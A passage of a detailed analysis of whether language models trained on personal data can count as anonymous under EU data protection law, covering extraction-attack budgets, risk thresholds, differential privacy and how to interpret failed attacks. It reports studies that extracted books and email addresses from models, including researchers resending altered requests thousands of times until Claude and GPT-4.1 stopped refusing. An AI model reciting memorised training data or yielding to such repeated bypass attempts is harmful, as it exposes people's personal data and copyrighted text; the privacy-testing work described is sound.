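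If the weights are public, the attacker doesn't have to pay a provider. Cooper and colleagues paid only for computing when they recovered nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B. They used beam search, which follows several of the most probable continuations in parallel.

Commercial services usually don't offer beam search, and they try to stop their models from reciting books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of these models in August and September 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued a book's opening when asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent altered versions of the request until the model complied. They then repeatedly asked each model to continue. As a control, they tried a novel published after the models' training, and none could continue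 its opening.

Books are a poor guide to personal data, because a famous novel may appear in the training data many times. A more relevant test, in *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), sent 5,000 prompts containing no information about anyone to GPT-J-6B, an open model trained partly on the Enron emails. On average, the answers included 374 different email addresses from the training data, or about one for every 13 prompts, though some of the matches may be lucky guesses. At a fifth of a cent per query, 5,000 prompts would cost $10.

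| Experiment | Model | Access | Attempts | Cost | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | Query service | Many short runs | $200 | Over 10,000 passages |
| Cooper and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Weights | One opening prompt | Computing only | Nearly all of *Harry Potter* |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Query service | 258 to get past refusals, then 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% of *Harry Potter* |
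| Ahmed and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Query service | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% of *Harry Potter* |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Grok 3 | Query service | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% of *Harry Potter* |
| Ahmed and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Query service | 5,179 to get past refusals, then 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% of *Harry Potter* |
| *On the Privacy of LLMs* | GPT-J-6B | Weights | 5,000 | Computing only | 374 email addresses |

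The dollar figures from Ahmed and colleagues exclude the attempts to get past refusals, which they describe as cheap. The figures also come from each model's most successful run, after the researchers had tried various settings, so a newcomer would probably spend more. Most of their runs on other books recovered 10% or less. Spending more did not reliably recover more text. Grok 3 produced 70.3% of *Harry Potter* for $8.16 but only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* for $42.36.

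Extracting a particular person's data is also much harder than extracting data about whoever happens to come up, as with the 374 email addresses. An attacker who wants Jana Orlik's record can't use someone else's, so dividing $200 by 10,000 passages does not give the cost of extracting hers. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) calls the harder task targeted reconstruction. It studies models that companies have fine-tuned on conversations with their own users, which is close to the supplier's situation.

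### When the effort becomes disproportionate

To exclude an attack because it takes too much effort, the supplier has to show what the EDPB's draft guidelines call "disproportionate effort in terms of time, cost and labour". An extraction attack's cost is mostly queries, accounts or rented computing. The time depends on how fast the service answers. The labour consists of designing prompts and checking results, and a language model can do much of both.

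Whether the effort is disproportionate depends partly on what the data are worth to the attacker. Six dollars is a lot to spend on an address the attacker can look up in a public register, but very little to a stalker who can't find the address anywhere else. So no single number of queries can be proportionate for every record and every attacker.

The main objection to any small query budget comes from paragraph 92 of the draft, which says that time and cost would not generally be prohibitive for running existing re-identification techniques. A supplier that stops its test at 100 queries therefore has to explain why a real attacker would stop there too, when the next thousand queries cost about $2.

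Some extractions remain unaffordable even under paragraph 92. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B can memorise a passage from a book yet have only a one in 10^21 chance of generating it. At a fifth of a cent per query, it would cost about six billion billion dollars to have a 95% chance of seeing such a passage. They therefore call memorised text "extractable" only if the model is nearly certain to generate it within a realistic query budget. Some attacks also do not improve with a larger budget. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, some models resisted the basic version of the attack at every budget tested.

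An attacker could clearly extract Orlik's address, at odds of one in a thousand, but clearly could not realistically extract a passage at one in 10^21. The supplier needs a rule for the difficult cases, where extraction would cost between a few hundred and a few hundred thousand dollars.

### A fixed number of queries

The simplest rule would give every tested attacker the same number of attempts, say 10,000 per person. This is easy to check and makes results comparable between models, but the models' ranking can depend on the number chosen. Nasr and colleagues sampled from two open models and found that the smaller one, Pythia 1.4B, at first produced more training text than GPT-Neo 6B. After far more sampling the order reversed, because the smaller model was running out of new passages.

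The rule fits the law badly because it does not account for what the attempts cost, what the data are worth, or how skilled the attacker is. A hired specialist can get more out of 10,000 queries than a beginner, as the 3.5% result for ordinary prompts suggests. If the attacker uses many accounts or works with others, the limit has to apply to all of them together, and the tester must then decide how many people might cooperate. The attacker needs no queries to obtain answers that earlier users have saved or posted online.

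When a model's weights are released, the number of queries means very little. An attacker who samples needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a text with a probability of 1%. Cooper and colleagues ran a form of beam search on Llama 2 7B for one such text, a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Using about as much computing as 20 samples, the search found close variants that accounted for most of that 1%. It can return up to 800 candidates with their exact probabilities, so the attacker can also rank them. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues add that one try is often enough to extract a text nearly verbatim even when its probability is only one in a thousand.

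### A sum of money tied to the value of the data

The tester could instead estimate how much each attacker would reasonably spend and work out how many queries that would buy. Suppose a tracing agency would find Orlik's address for $100. A debt collector then has little reason to spend more than $100 on the model. At a fifth of a cent per query, $100 buys 50,000 queries, which give at least a 95% chance of extracting any record that the model produces at least once in 16,000 answers on average.

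This rule follows the legal test most closely, and it handles extra accounts and hired specialists well because their cost comes out of the same $100. But specialists can reuse their work. Once someone has developed an attack on a particular model, the next client may pay only for the queries, so the tester shouldn't charge the full development cost to every target.

An attacker may also spend more when seeking many people's records. A data broker who would pay ten cents for an address has no reason to spend $100 extracting Orlik's. But if the model might hold a million customers' addresses, the broker could justify spending up to $100,000, enough for 50 million queries, and keep whatever addresses come out. The tester should therefore set one budget for an attacker who wants a particular person's data and another for one who would take anybody's.

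If the weights are released, the attacker can spend the same sum on computing time instead of queries. Because the developer cannot recall the weights, the budget should allow for cheaper computing and better methods in later years. The EDPB does not say how large this margin should be.

The valuation is the weak point, because no market price reflects what Orlik's address is worth to a violent former partner. The supplier also has an interest in a low estimate. It should explain how it reached the figure and use the highest plausible value, not the average. Saved answers also remain a problem, because the attacker benefits from queries that other people paid for.

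### The limit the service enforces

Hayes and colleagues do not recommend values for n and p, because the right choice depends on how sensitive the information is. They suggest that a developer could estimate how many queries an attacker can afford, check that extraction would take more than that, and enforce the limit by restricting the rate of queries. This approach suits the supplier because it can document a technical limit more easily than it can estimate an attacker's finances.

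But a rate limit only slows an attacker down. At 100 queries a day per account, an attacker can make 3,000 attempts in a month with one account, or in a day with 30. Anthropic's figures for the copying of Claude average roughly 670 exchanges per fraudulent account, so a cap of 1,000 per account might not have stopped many of those accounts. The supplier should use the enforced limit as the attacker's query budget only if it can show how many accounts one person could realistically get. It might do this by tying each account to a customer contract.

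Refusals are even less dependable than rate limits. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but Ahmed and colleagues found that it sometimes refused a request and later answered the same one.

An enforced query limit doesn't affect answers the service has already given, and it no longer applies if someone publishes or steals the weights. The EDPB says more generally that restricting access is not enough by itself to make data anonymous.

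### Disclosure without an attacker

None of these rules works for the clerk who has no motive and gets Orlik's address by accident. The clerk isn't looking for her, but the supplier's staff may send the model a great many prompts in the course of their work. Suppose 20 clerks each generate 50 letters a day on 220 working days, or 220,000 letters a year. If the chance that a routine letter to somebody else contains Orlik's address is only one in 100,000, there is an 89% chance that this will happen at least once in the year.

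For accidental disclosure, the query budget should therefore be the number of answers the service is likely to give over its lifetime. The same number is a reasonable starting point for saved answers, since anyone who later collects them can find only what the model has already produced. The tester should use ordinary prompts here, because the clerks are not trying to extract anything.

### Choosing a budget for the supplier

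For deliberate attacks, money is the best of the three bases for setting the number of queries, because it can represent both the attacker's effort and the value of the data. If the supplier shows that an enforced limit holds across accounts, the tester can reduce the number of attempts that the money buys. For attackers who have the model's weights, the tester should calculate q directly and include search methods such as beam search. A fixed number of queries is still useful for comparing two versions of the same model, provided the tester checks that their ranking stays the same at larger budgets.

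Once the supplier has calculated q, it can report the chance of success at several budgets with almost no extra work. For Orlik's address, at a fifth of a cent per query, the chance is 39% with a budget of $1 and over 99% with $10. An authority that considers the supplier's chosen budget too small can look up the result for a larger one.

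## How low the success rate must be

Suppose the energy supplier has chosen its attackers, success events and budgets, and finds that a specialist with $100 to spend has a 2% chance of extracting Jana Orlik's address. Whether the model is anonymous then depends on whether 2% is "insignificant". An insignificant risk can be above zero, but neither the EDPB nor the Court of Justice has set a numerical threshold. Health data regulators have worked with similar standards for years, and some have set one.

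### What health regulators chose

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, no longer restricts patient data once a hospital or insurer has de-identified it. The organization can do this by removing the identifiers on a set list, such as names, phone numbers and most dates, provided it doesn't know that the remaining data could still identify someone. Or it can have an expert determine that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information.

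The US health department (HHS) has declined to set a number for "very small". Its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) explains that the same data can be safe in one setting and risky in another, so the expert has to define an acceptable risk for the recipient in question. For example, anyone could get North Carolina's voter register for free, while Wisconsin's cost over $15,000. An expert might therefore consider the same patient records riskier in North Carolina, where matching them with names costs less. Some experts also put an expiry date on their findings, because technology and the available data change.

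According to HHS, the combination of date of birth, gender and five-digit ZIP code is unique for over half of US residents. The combination of year of birth, gender and the first three digits of the ZIP code is unique for about 0.04%, which HHS lists as an example of low risk. But 0.04% of the US population is more than 100,000 people. Under the GDPR, a low average would not be enough, because the likelihood must be insignificant for each person.

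The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and Health Canada publish clinical trial reports from drug companies, which must anonymise them first. Both regulators encourage a maximum re-identification risk of 9%, according to EMA's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024). The company enters this target on a form, calculates the risk that remains after anonymisation, and should end up at or below the target. EMA's *Summary of changes to the 'External guidance'* records that the form has since become mandatory. A company can still describe its risk in words, such as "low", but must justify doing so.

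The threshold is roughly one in eleven. It probably comes from an older convention in health statistics of leaving groups of fewer than eleven people out of published tables. The same idea underlies k-anonymity, which EMA gives as an example of how to measure risk. Data are k-anonymous if at least k people share every combination of indirect identifiers, such as age, sex and country. If eleven patients share the same combination, an attacker who knows the target is one of them and picks one at random has about a 9% chance of being right.

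The calculated risk depends on which people the company counts. Suppose a report mentions a 70-year-old woman from Latvia. If two women in the trial fit that description, the risk within the trial is 50%. If 20 women fit it across all similar trials, the company can report 5% for the same text. EMA lets companies choose among such reference populations, from a single trial to all patients in a region. EMA's *Analysis of clinical reports published in the context of Policy 0070* notes that companies working to the 0.09 threshold used different methods and made less conservative assumptions about the data set and the attacker's knowledge. Reports that meet the threshold may therefore protect patients to different degrees.

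The precedent has some weight in Europe because EMA is an EU body, and its *External guidance on the implementation of the European Medicines Agency policy* applies a predecessor of the reasonable-means test in Recital 26. EMA asks for a "very low" risk when a company releases data to the public, and accepts that a higher risk may be tolerable when contracts and security controls protect the data. So it has treated a calculated risk of 9% as compatible with anonymity, even for publication. But EMA is not a data protection authority, and it encourages the 9% figure without requiring it.

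The supplier also can't apply 9% directly to its model, because the figure measures identification, not extraction. With eleven patients who look alike, the attacker can't tell a correct guess from a wrong one, so the 9% limits how confident the attacker can be in any match. But suppose 9% of attacks on the model produced Orlik's address, and the attackers could recognise it because the model kept repeating it. Each successful attacker would then be almost certain the address was right, so a 9% success rate seems far too high.

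### An absolute probability

The simplest threshold for a model is a maximum probability that extraction succeeds, such as 1% for each person within a stated budget. This stays close to the legal wording, which is about likelihood, and outsiders can easily check it. The regulators' threshold of 0.09 is of this type.

A 1% limit on the success rate works badly for facts that are easy to guess. If 70% of the supplier's customers live in Eastmere, an attacker's chance of guessing Orlik's town will be above 1% with any model, even one trained without her letters.

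The same threshold may be too lenient for facts that are very hard to guess. Suppose an attacker has a 0.5% chance of getting the model to reveal the 20-digit meter number in Orlik's letter. This is within the 1% limit, but nobody could guess such a number, so practically every success would come from her data. If the chance were the same for each of a million customers, attacks on all of them would extract about 5,000 meter numbers.

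A single percentage also doesn't reflect how much harm a disclosure would do. A 1% chance that a landlord learns about a missed payment is less serious than a 1% chance that a violent former partner learns an address. The tester can account for this only indirectly, by giving the more determined attacker a larger budget.

### An increase over guessing

The tester can instead measure how much the model improves on the baseline guess rate. This measure fits the EDPB's comparison between models trained with and without one person's data. It also solves the Eastmere problem, because the increase is zero if a model that never saw Orlik's letters succeeds just as often.

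A dispute over the US census shows why an attack's success rate must be compared with a baseline. Francis and Wagner recount that in 2019 John Abowd of the Census Bureau published the results of an attack on the Bureau's own tables from the 2010 census. The attack correctly reconstructed the records of 46% of the population and re-identified 17%. Two years later, Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper showed that assigning characteristics at random from national statistics reconstructed records about as well. The Bureau also reported that the attack could infer people's race and ethnicity, but Francis found that assuming everybody belonged to the largest group on their block gave better results.

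In a revised analysis, Abowd and colleagues set aside everyone who belonged to the largest group on their block and compared the attack on the remaining people with a random guess. The researchers could still predict race and ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population, or about 900,000 people. The better baseline removed most of the apparent risk but left a serious risk for a minority.

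A tester who uses this type of threshold must decide whether to measure the increase as a ratio or as a difference. Ratios exaggerate changes in very small probabilities. If the model raises the chance of guessing Orlik's meter number from one in 10^20 to one in a million, the ratio is 100 trillion, but an attacker would still almost never get the number. Ratios also understate changes in large probabilities. If a landlord's estimate of the chance that Orlik has missed payments rises from 50% to 95%, the ratio is only 1.9, but the landlord may well turn her down.

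Differences handle both cases better, but equal differences can have very different consequences. Five extra percentage points on Orlik's town would hardly matter to a debt collector, but a rise from almost zero to 5% for her exact address could lead a stalker to her home. Neither a ratio nor a difference fully captures the EDPB's criterion, which is a significantly different belief that somebody could act on.

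For the comparison, Francis and Wagner recommend the best prediction anyone could make with all the original data except the target's. They want to find out what someone could infer about the target without the target's own record, and do not claim that a real attacker would have all that other data. The supplier may be tempted to use a guesser that has seen some of Orlik's letters, which would understate the leak.

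### A price per record

The threshold could also be an amount of money. If each query costs c and extracts the record with probability q, a successful extraction costs c/q on average. At $0.002 per query, extracting Orlik's address costs an average of $2 if q is one in a thousand and $2,000 if q is one in a million. The supplier would call its model anonymous if every customer's record cost more to extract than anyone would reasonably pay.

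Like a budget set in money, a price reflects the Court's exclusion of disproportionate effort and makes a specialist's attack comparable with a beginner's.

The cost of querying a model falls over time. If it halved every year, an extraction that costs $1,000 today would cost about $31 after five years. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce costs further. A published model could therefore meet the threshold at release and fail it a few years later without having changed.

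An average price can also obscure individual records that are cheap to extract. If most customers' records cost $10,000 to extract and Orlik's costs $2, the average is useless for judging the risk to her. Price is also meaningless for accidental disclosure, which costs the clerk nothing.

These problems are smaller if the tester uses money only to set the attacker's budget. The threshold can then be an absolute limit on how much the model raises the attacker's chance, within that budget, of learning a given fact about any one person. The limit might be one percentage point over the baseline. The tester should count only successes that the attacker could recognise, and report separately any small increase that could still change somebody's decision. One percentage point is stricter than the health regulators' 9%, but the meter number shows that it may still be too lenient for some secrets.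 The GDPR does not require this figure, so the supplier would have to defend it for its own data.

### Each person, or anyone at all

Two passages in the EDPB's draft guidelines make it unclear whose risk the threshold should limit. Paragraph 36 requires an insignificant likelihood for every individual, while under paragraph 87 a technique can count as successful even if it works against only one person. Brännvall and colleagues conclude from these passages that the supplier needs evidence about individual records, but they do not propose a maximum risk.

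Suppose a model was trained on data about ten million people, and each of them faces a risk of one in a million. Under paragraph 36 alone, this looks safe. But if an attacker tries all ten million and the outcomes are independent, the chance that every attempt fails is

(1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ e^(−10) ≈ 0.00005

The chance of at least one success is therefore about 99.995%, and the attacker can expect about ten successes. With the supplier's one million customers, that chance would be 63%. To keep it below 1% for ten million people, each person's risk would have to be about one in a billion.

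The result changes if the outcomes are not independent. For example, if all the risk comes from one flaw that exposes either everyone or nobody, the chance of any success is only one in a million, but a success would reveal ten million records. The expected number of people exposed is ten whether or not the outcomes are independent.

If "one in a million each" is only an average, the data could include ten people whose records are certain to be extracted, and the model would then fail paragraph 36. The two paragraphs conflict only if everybody faces the same tiny risk.

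In that situation, the law seems better interpreted as limiting each person's risk. Paragraph 87 refers back to paragraph 36 in a footnote, so the EDPB probably meant it as a warning against excusing a reliable attack on one unusual person because it fails on everyone else. If the law instead limited the chance of an attack succeeding on anyone, the same risk to Orlik could be acceptable while the supplier had 10,000 customers and unacceptable once it had ten million. The supplier could also improve its result by dividing its customers among many separate models, without making any customer safer.

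The other interpretation still has some merit. If the attacker identifies someone, the information about that person is no longer anonymous, and the EDPB treats a dataset that mixes anonymous and personal data as entirely personal data. A supplier that expects ten successful extractions therefore has reason to expect its anonymity claim to fail eventually for at least some attackers.

Cost helps to separate harmless cases from worrying ones. If an attacker must spend $6 per person for a one-in-a-million chance of extracting that person's record, trying all ten million people costs $60 million, or about $6 million per record extracted, which hardly anyone would spend. But in an untargeted attack, a single prompt can extract anybody's record, and routine letters can disclose data at no extra cost. The supplier should therefore report both the highest risk for any individual and how many people's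 data it expects an untargeted attack or a year of ordinary use to expose.

### The limit that differential privacy sets

Attack tests can only estimate these risks, but differential privacy puts a mathematical upper limit on them. It adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence. A smaller value of its parameter, epsilon (ε), means stronger protection. Under "pure" differential privacy, the strictest form, no training outcome can be more than e^ε times as likely with a given record as without it. That factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 2,981 at ε = 8.

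Che and colleagues turn this into a limit on extraction. Let κ (kappa) be the baseline guess rate, which is the best chance of naming a secret in m guesses without the trained model. The guesser may know everything else, including the rest of the training data. Let Ext be the chance that an attacker who has access to the model puts the secret on a list of m final guesses. Then

Ext ≤ e^ε × κ

With differential privacy, access to the model can multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most e^ε. If the model was trained without the record that contains the secret, it gives no information about the secret, so the attacker's list contains the secret with a probability of at most κ. Adding the record to the training data can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, including the outcome that the secret is on the list.

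Developers of language models usually rely on a weaker form called approximate differential privacy, which permits a small extra probability, delta (δ). The limit becomes

Ext ≤ δ + e^ε × κ

Both are special cases of Ext ≤ 1 − f(κ). For a given rate of false alarms, f is the lowest possible rate of missed detections for any test that tries to tell a model trained with the record from one trained without it.

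The attacker may send any number of prompts, because m counts only the final guesses. This differs from an attack test, in which a larger query budget can always change the result. However, an attacker who collects 3,000 different addresses and visits them all has made 3,000 guesses, so the limit rises accordingly.

Che and colleagues also constructed a process that reaches the limit for certain baselines. A tighter limit for those baselines would therefore require knowing more about the training than ε. A particular model may leak much less than the limit allows.

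### Which secrets the limit protects

The formula gives a useful guarantee only if the secret was hard to guess to begin with. Che and colleagues measure this with min-entropy, H = −log2(p) bits, where p is the probability of the secret's most likely value. A fair coin toss has one bit, and each additional bit halves the chance that the best single guess is right.

With m guesses, the baseline κ is at most m × 2^(−H). To keep extraction below a chosen risk level τ (tau) under pure differential privacy, it is enough that e^ε × m × 2^(−H) ≤ τ. Solving for H gives the rule, which Che and colleagues prove for risk levels up to 50%:

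H ≥ ε × log2(e) + log2(m/τ)

With ε = 8, one guess and a risk level of 1%, the first term is 8 × 1.443, or about 11.5 bits, and the second is log2(100), or about 6.6 bits, so the secret needs about 18.2 bits. A random nine-digit number has about 29.9 bits, which is more than enough. A date of birth has too few, only about 15 bits even if the attacker has to consider every day of a century.

The table shows the highest chance of extraction that pure differential privacy allows with one guess, assuming that all the numbers and dates within each row are equally likely.

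| Secret | Min-entropy | Without the model | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random nine-digit number | 29.9 bits | 1 in a billion | 3 in a billion | 3 in a million |
| Random six-digit customer number | 19.9 bits | 1 in a million | 3 in a million | 0.3% |
| Date of birth within a century | 15.2 bits | 0.003% | 0.007% | 8% |
| Birthday, if the attacker knows the year | 8.5 bits | 0.3% | 0.7% | Over 99.9% |
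| Orlik's town, if 70% of customers live in Eastmere | 0.5 bits | 70% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

If the limit is high, differential privacy alone does not rule out that somebody can extract the secret. Extraction may still be impossible, but the supplier needs other evidence to show this.

Side information can make a secret easier to guess and so move it down the table. Orlik's customer number has six digits and would qualify at ε = 8 if the supplier had assigned it at random. If the supplier numbers its customers in order, and her former partner knows she was one of 50,000 people who joined in a particular year, the number has only 15.6 bits. The limit then rises from 0.3% to 6%.

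Allowing more guesses also weakens the guarantee. Ten guesses instead of one raise the requirement by about 3.3 bits, to 21.5 bits. A random six-digit number has only about 20 bits, so it no longer meets the requirement.

If the guarantee covers single records and the same secret appears in k of them, kε replaces ε in the rule, so the secret needs more bits to qualify. At ε = 8, a nine-digit number has 29.9 bits and just qualifies with two copies, which require 29.7 bits. Three copies require 41.3 bits, so it no longer qualifies. An email thread that quotes Orlik's letter three times could have this effect, unless the supplier applied the guarantee to all the data about one customer together.

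How much protection a given ε provides depends on what counts as a successful attack. At ε = 8, an attacker trying to extract a random nine-digit number has almost no chance. But the same limit still allows an attacker using membership inference to recognise nearly every training record with almost no false alarms, so it guarantees little if membership itself reveals a debt.

The supplier can also use the formula in reverse, choosing a limit and calculating the ε needed for a particular secret. To keep the limit at 1%, it would need an ε of about 5.9 for a full date of birth, and about 1.3 for a birthday when the attacker knows the year. The lower ε requires more noise, which would make the model less accurate. No ε can bring the limit for Orlik's town below 1%, because an attacker can already guess the town 70% of the time without the model.

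### What an authority might make of ε

The draft guidelines do not address differential privacy, so the supplier can't know how much a proven ε would count. The EDPB's 2024 opinion mentions the technique only as an example of how a developer can protect privacy during training, and gives no acceptable value for ε.

A supplier could make a good legal argument from the rest of the draft. As Brännvall and colleagues point out, differential privacy limits how much any inference can differ between models trained with and without a person's data, which is the comparison the EDPB recommends. The limit applies to every record, including unusual ones, so it suits the requirement that each individual be protected. It also covers future attacks, which makes it especially valuable for published weights.

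But an authority would still have to decide how large a change in belief is significant. If ε is close to zero, the two models are almost indistinguishable, and it is hard to see how any inference could depend on one person's data. At ε = 8, a guess can become nearly 3,000 times as likely to be right. That increase is harmless if the secret is a random nine-digit number but may not be if it is a date of birth, and an authority that declared ε = 8 acceptable would be approving both.

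The authority would also have to check whose data the guarantee covers. Brännvall and colleagues note that it may cover a single record or everything about one person, and the EDPB requires protection for people. Even a guarantee for all of Orlik's data does not cover her brother's letters. Such letters raise κ in Che and colleagues' formula, and an authority might not accept that whatever they reveal about her then counts as something the attacker could have guessed without her record.

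EMA wrote that differential privacy may not be applicable to its clinical reports, because all users receive the same documents. EMA seems to assume a system that adds noise separately to each user's answers. The reasoning does not apply to a language model, because the developer can add the noise during training and give everyone the same weights.

Until the EDPB takes a position, the supplier should not present ε on its own as proof of anonymity. It should state whether the guarantee covers a letter or a customer, list the facts it wants to protect and their baseline guess rates, and calculate the limit for each fact. An authority can then compare those limits with whatever likelihood it considers insignificant.

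## What a failed attack proves

If the energy supplier did not train its model with differential privacy, it has no mathematical limit to show an authority and must rely on attack tests. If a skilled tester then spends a month trying to extract Jana Orlik's record and fails, the supplier still can't conclude that nobody can extract it.

According to paragraph 55 of the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), if a model withstands widely known, state-of-the-art attacks, this is evidence only that it resists those attacks. The EDPB therefore tells authorities to consider the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of the tests, and not just whether the model passed.

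A test can find no leak for several reasons. The model may leak very little, or the attack may be too weak to expose a leak. As Brännvall and colleagues point out, a good attack can also miss a leak if the tester tries it on too few records or reports only an average.

### Three divided by the number of attempts

Suppose the tester made N independent attempts to extract Orlik's address, and all of them failed. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of N failures in a row is (1 − q)^N. A high q would make such a run very unlikely. Statisticians commonly reject any value of q that would produce the run less than 5% of the time, so the highest value they cannot reject is the solution of

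(1 − q)^N = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large N the solution is close to 3/N. The tester can then be 95% confident that the success rate is at most three divided by the number of attempts.

After 3,000 failed attempts, the attack's success rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker who makes a million attempts can expect about 1,000 successes.

The same formula gives the number of attempts a convincing test needs. Suppose the supplier wants to show that an attacker with $100, enough for 50,000 queries, has at most a 1% chance of getting Orlik's address. The success rate per query must then be no higher than about one in five million, and showing this takes 15 million failed attempts. At a fifth of a cent each, they would cost $30,000 for one customer.

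The supplier can calculate q for a given prompt and wording from the model's token probabilities, without repeated sampling. But an attacker could write endless other prompts, so the tester still has to generalise from the ones they tried. The 3/N limit applies only to attempts of the same kind. If the tester used 3,000 ordinary customer questions, a specialist's prompt might still work half the time. With sampling switched off, the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the tester learns no more from sending it 3,000 times than from sending it once.

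The meaning of the 0.1% limit also depends on whom the tester targets. It applies to Orlik if the tester makes all 3,000 attempts on her record. If the tester instead makes one attempt on each of 3,000 randomly chosen customers, the limit applies to the average success rate across all customers. Among a million customers, 1,000 could then have records that come out every time, and Orlik could be one of them.

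### Treating the test as a measurement

Brännvall and colleagues want re-identification tests to meet the same standard as laboratory measurements. A laboratory that finds no lead in drinking water also has to know the smallest amount of lead its method can detect. Before anyone relies on a re-identification test, its developers should likewise try it on cases where they already know how much a model leaks. They should then state the test's detection limit (the smallest leakage it would reliably find), its bias (any systematic error) and its uncertainty (how much the result could vary by chance).

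The main example is a membership inference test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. The tester applies it to 1,000 training records. Even if the model leaks nothing, the tester should expect one flag. Three or more flags would occur by chance 8% of the time, and four or more 1.9% of the time. The tester therefore needs at least four flags to conclude, at the usual 5% level, that the model leaks.

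The attack has at least a 95% chance of producing four flags only if about 0.67% or more of the records leak, even if it recognises every leaking record. This detection limit corresponds to about 6,700 people if the 1,000 records are a random sample of the supplier's million customers. The limit rises to 1.35% if the attack recognises only half of the leaking records, and to 6.8% if it recognises a tenth.

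The table shows what happens in larger tests with the same rate of false flags, again assuming that the attack recognises every leaking record.

| Training records tested | Flags needed | Detection limit | Leaking records in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.67% | About 7 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 0.13% | About 13 |
| 100,000 | 118 | 0.036% | About 36 |

A larger test can detect a smaller share of leaking records, but it can also miss more people, which is a problem under a legal standard that protects each individual. If Orlik's record were the only one leaking among the 1,000, and the attack flagged it every time, the test would still reach four flags only 8% of the time.

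A test can also underestimate the risk. In a study by Mattern and colleagues, cited by Brännvall and colleagues, an attack compared a fine-tuned language model with a reference model trained on similar text. It identified 18.9% of the training records when the reference text came from the same source as the training data, but 4.9% when it came from a different source. If the supplier's tester trained the reference model on business letters from the internet instead of the supplier's own letters, the test could make the model look much safer than it is.

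Other mistakes make an attack look too successful. Suppose the tester compares training letters from 2024 with letters from 2026 that were not in the training data. An attack could tell them apart by the prices in them, without using any information from the model. Das and colleagues found this kind of flaw in eight published test collections, where guesses made without looking at the model beat the attacks researchers were evaluating. The supplier can prevent it by setting aside a random group of letters before training.

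Brännvall and colleagues also borrow rules for doubtful cases. One is to compare the threshold with the upper end of the uncertainty range rather than the measured rate. If the supplier's threshold is 1% and all 100 attempts fail, the measured rate is zero but the upper end is about 3%, so the model has not passed. To pass, it would need about 300 attempts with no successes. The tester should also choose the attacks and thresholds before seeing results, because someone who tries many combinations can report whichever one makes the model look safe.

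The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with a laboratory. Chemists can prepare a sample with a known amount of lead, and the next sample will behave in much the same way. There is no comparable reference model with a known amount of leakage, and an attack that works on one model may fail on another because the data or the training settings differ. Validation can therefore show that a test would have found certain leaks under certain conditions, but not that no better attack exists. It makes a null result more informative, but the limitation in paragraph 55 remains.

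### Formal, empirical and indirect evidence

A failed attack is one of several kinds of evidence that a supplier can offer. Brännvall and colleagues classify the results of attack tests as empirical evidence, mathematical guarantees such as differential privacy as formal evidence, and documentation of how the developer built the model as indirect evidence.

Formal evidence sets an upper limit on leakage, and a successful attack sets a lower limit. If an attack extracts 2% of the records, the best possible attack extracts at least 2%. If the attack extracts nothing, the lower limit is zero, which was already known before the test. The value of a null result therefore depends entirely on the number of attempts and the attack's proven sensitivity.

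Indirect evidence is easy to gather and tends to be more useful for showing that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. For example, the supplier can compare how well the model predicts letters from its training set with how well it predicts letters it has never seen. A large gap indicates that the model has retained details of individual letters. A small gap is a good sign, but because it is an average, the model can still have memorised a few unusual records.

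In one of the paper's scenarios, a hospital wants to release a simple statistical model with a handful of coefficients, based on several thousand patients, and argues that documentation is enough. Brännvall and colleagues leave open whether it is. The argument is much weaker for the supplier, whose language model has billions of parameters and could store many letters.

### Planting records to find

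The supplier can measure how sensitive an attack is by planting canaries. It might invent 200 customers, give each a random 20-digit meter number, and add letters about them to the training data. The tester then attacks the finished model. If the attack recovers 120 of the 200 meter numbers, its sensitivity to records of this kind is about 60%.

This lets us interpret a null result on real customers. If the same attack recovers nothing about 1,000 randomly chosen customers, the 3/N rule gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of successful extraction. But the attack misses about 40% of what it could have found, so the share of customers with exposed records could be as high as 0.3% divided by 0.6, or 0.5%, which is 5,000 people out of a million customers.

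If the attack recovers none of the canaries, its failure to extract Orlik's record proves very little. The model may have retained nothing, or the attack may not work. To find out which, the tester can run the attack on a model that leaks by design. Brännvall and colleagues report that the developers of Anonymeter, a tool for testing artificial datasets, took this approach by copying a known share of real records into a dataset and checking whether the measured risk rose with that share. It usually did, but one of the three attacks failed the check on two of the datasets.

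Canaries have to resemble the records most at risk. If a thread quotes Orlik's details ten times, a canary that appears once will understate the risk to her. Even with good canaries, the supplier is assuming that real records are as easy to extract as invented ones.

Canaries must also be hard to guess, especially when the tester is checking a claim of differential privacy. Che and colleagues derive this condition from their limit on extraction. Suppose a developer claims a guarantee of ε = 1, and the tester plants canaries that an attacker could guess 10% of the time without access to the model. The guarantee allows an attacker to succeed up to 27% of the time, so recovering a quarter of the canaries would not contradict the claim. If the canaries were random nine-digit numbers, the guarantee would allow a success rate of only about three in a billion, so recovering even a few out of 200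 would contradict the claim.

### One person behind the average

Membership inference tests often report the share of records that an attack classifies correctly. That figure can hide the risk to the most exposed people, so many researchers prefer the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. This is the share of training records that the attack identifies when the tester sets it to wrongly flag very few records from outside the training data.

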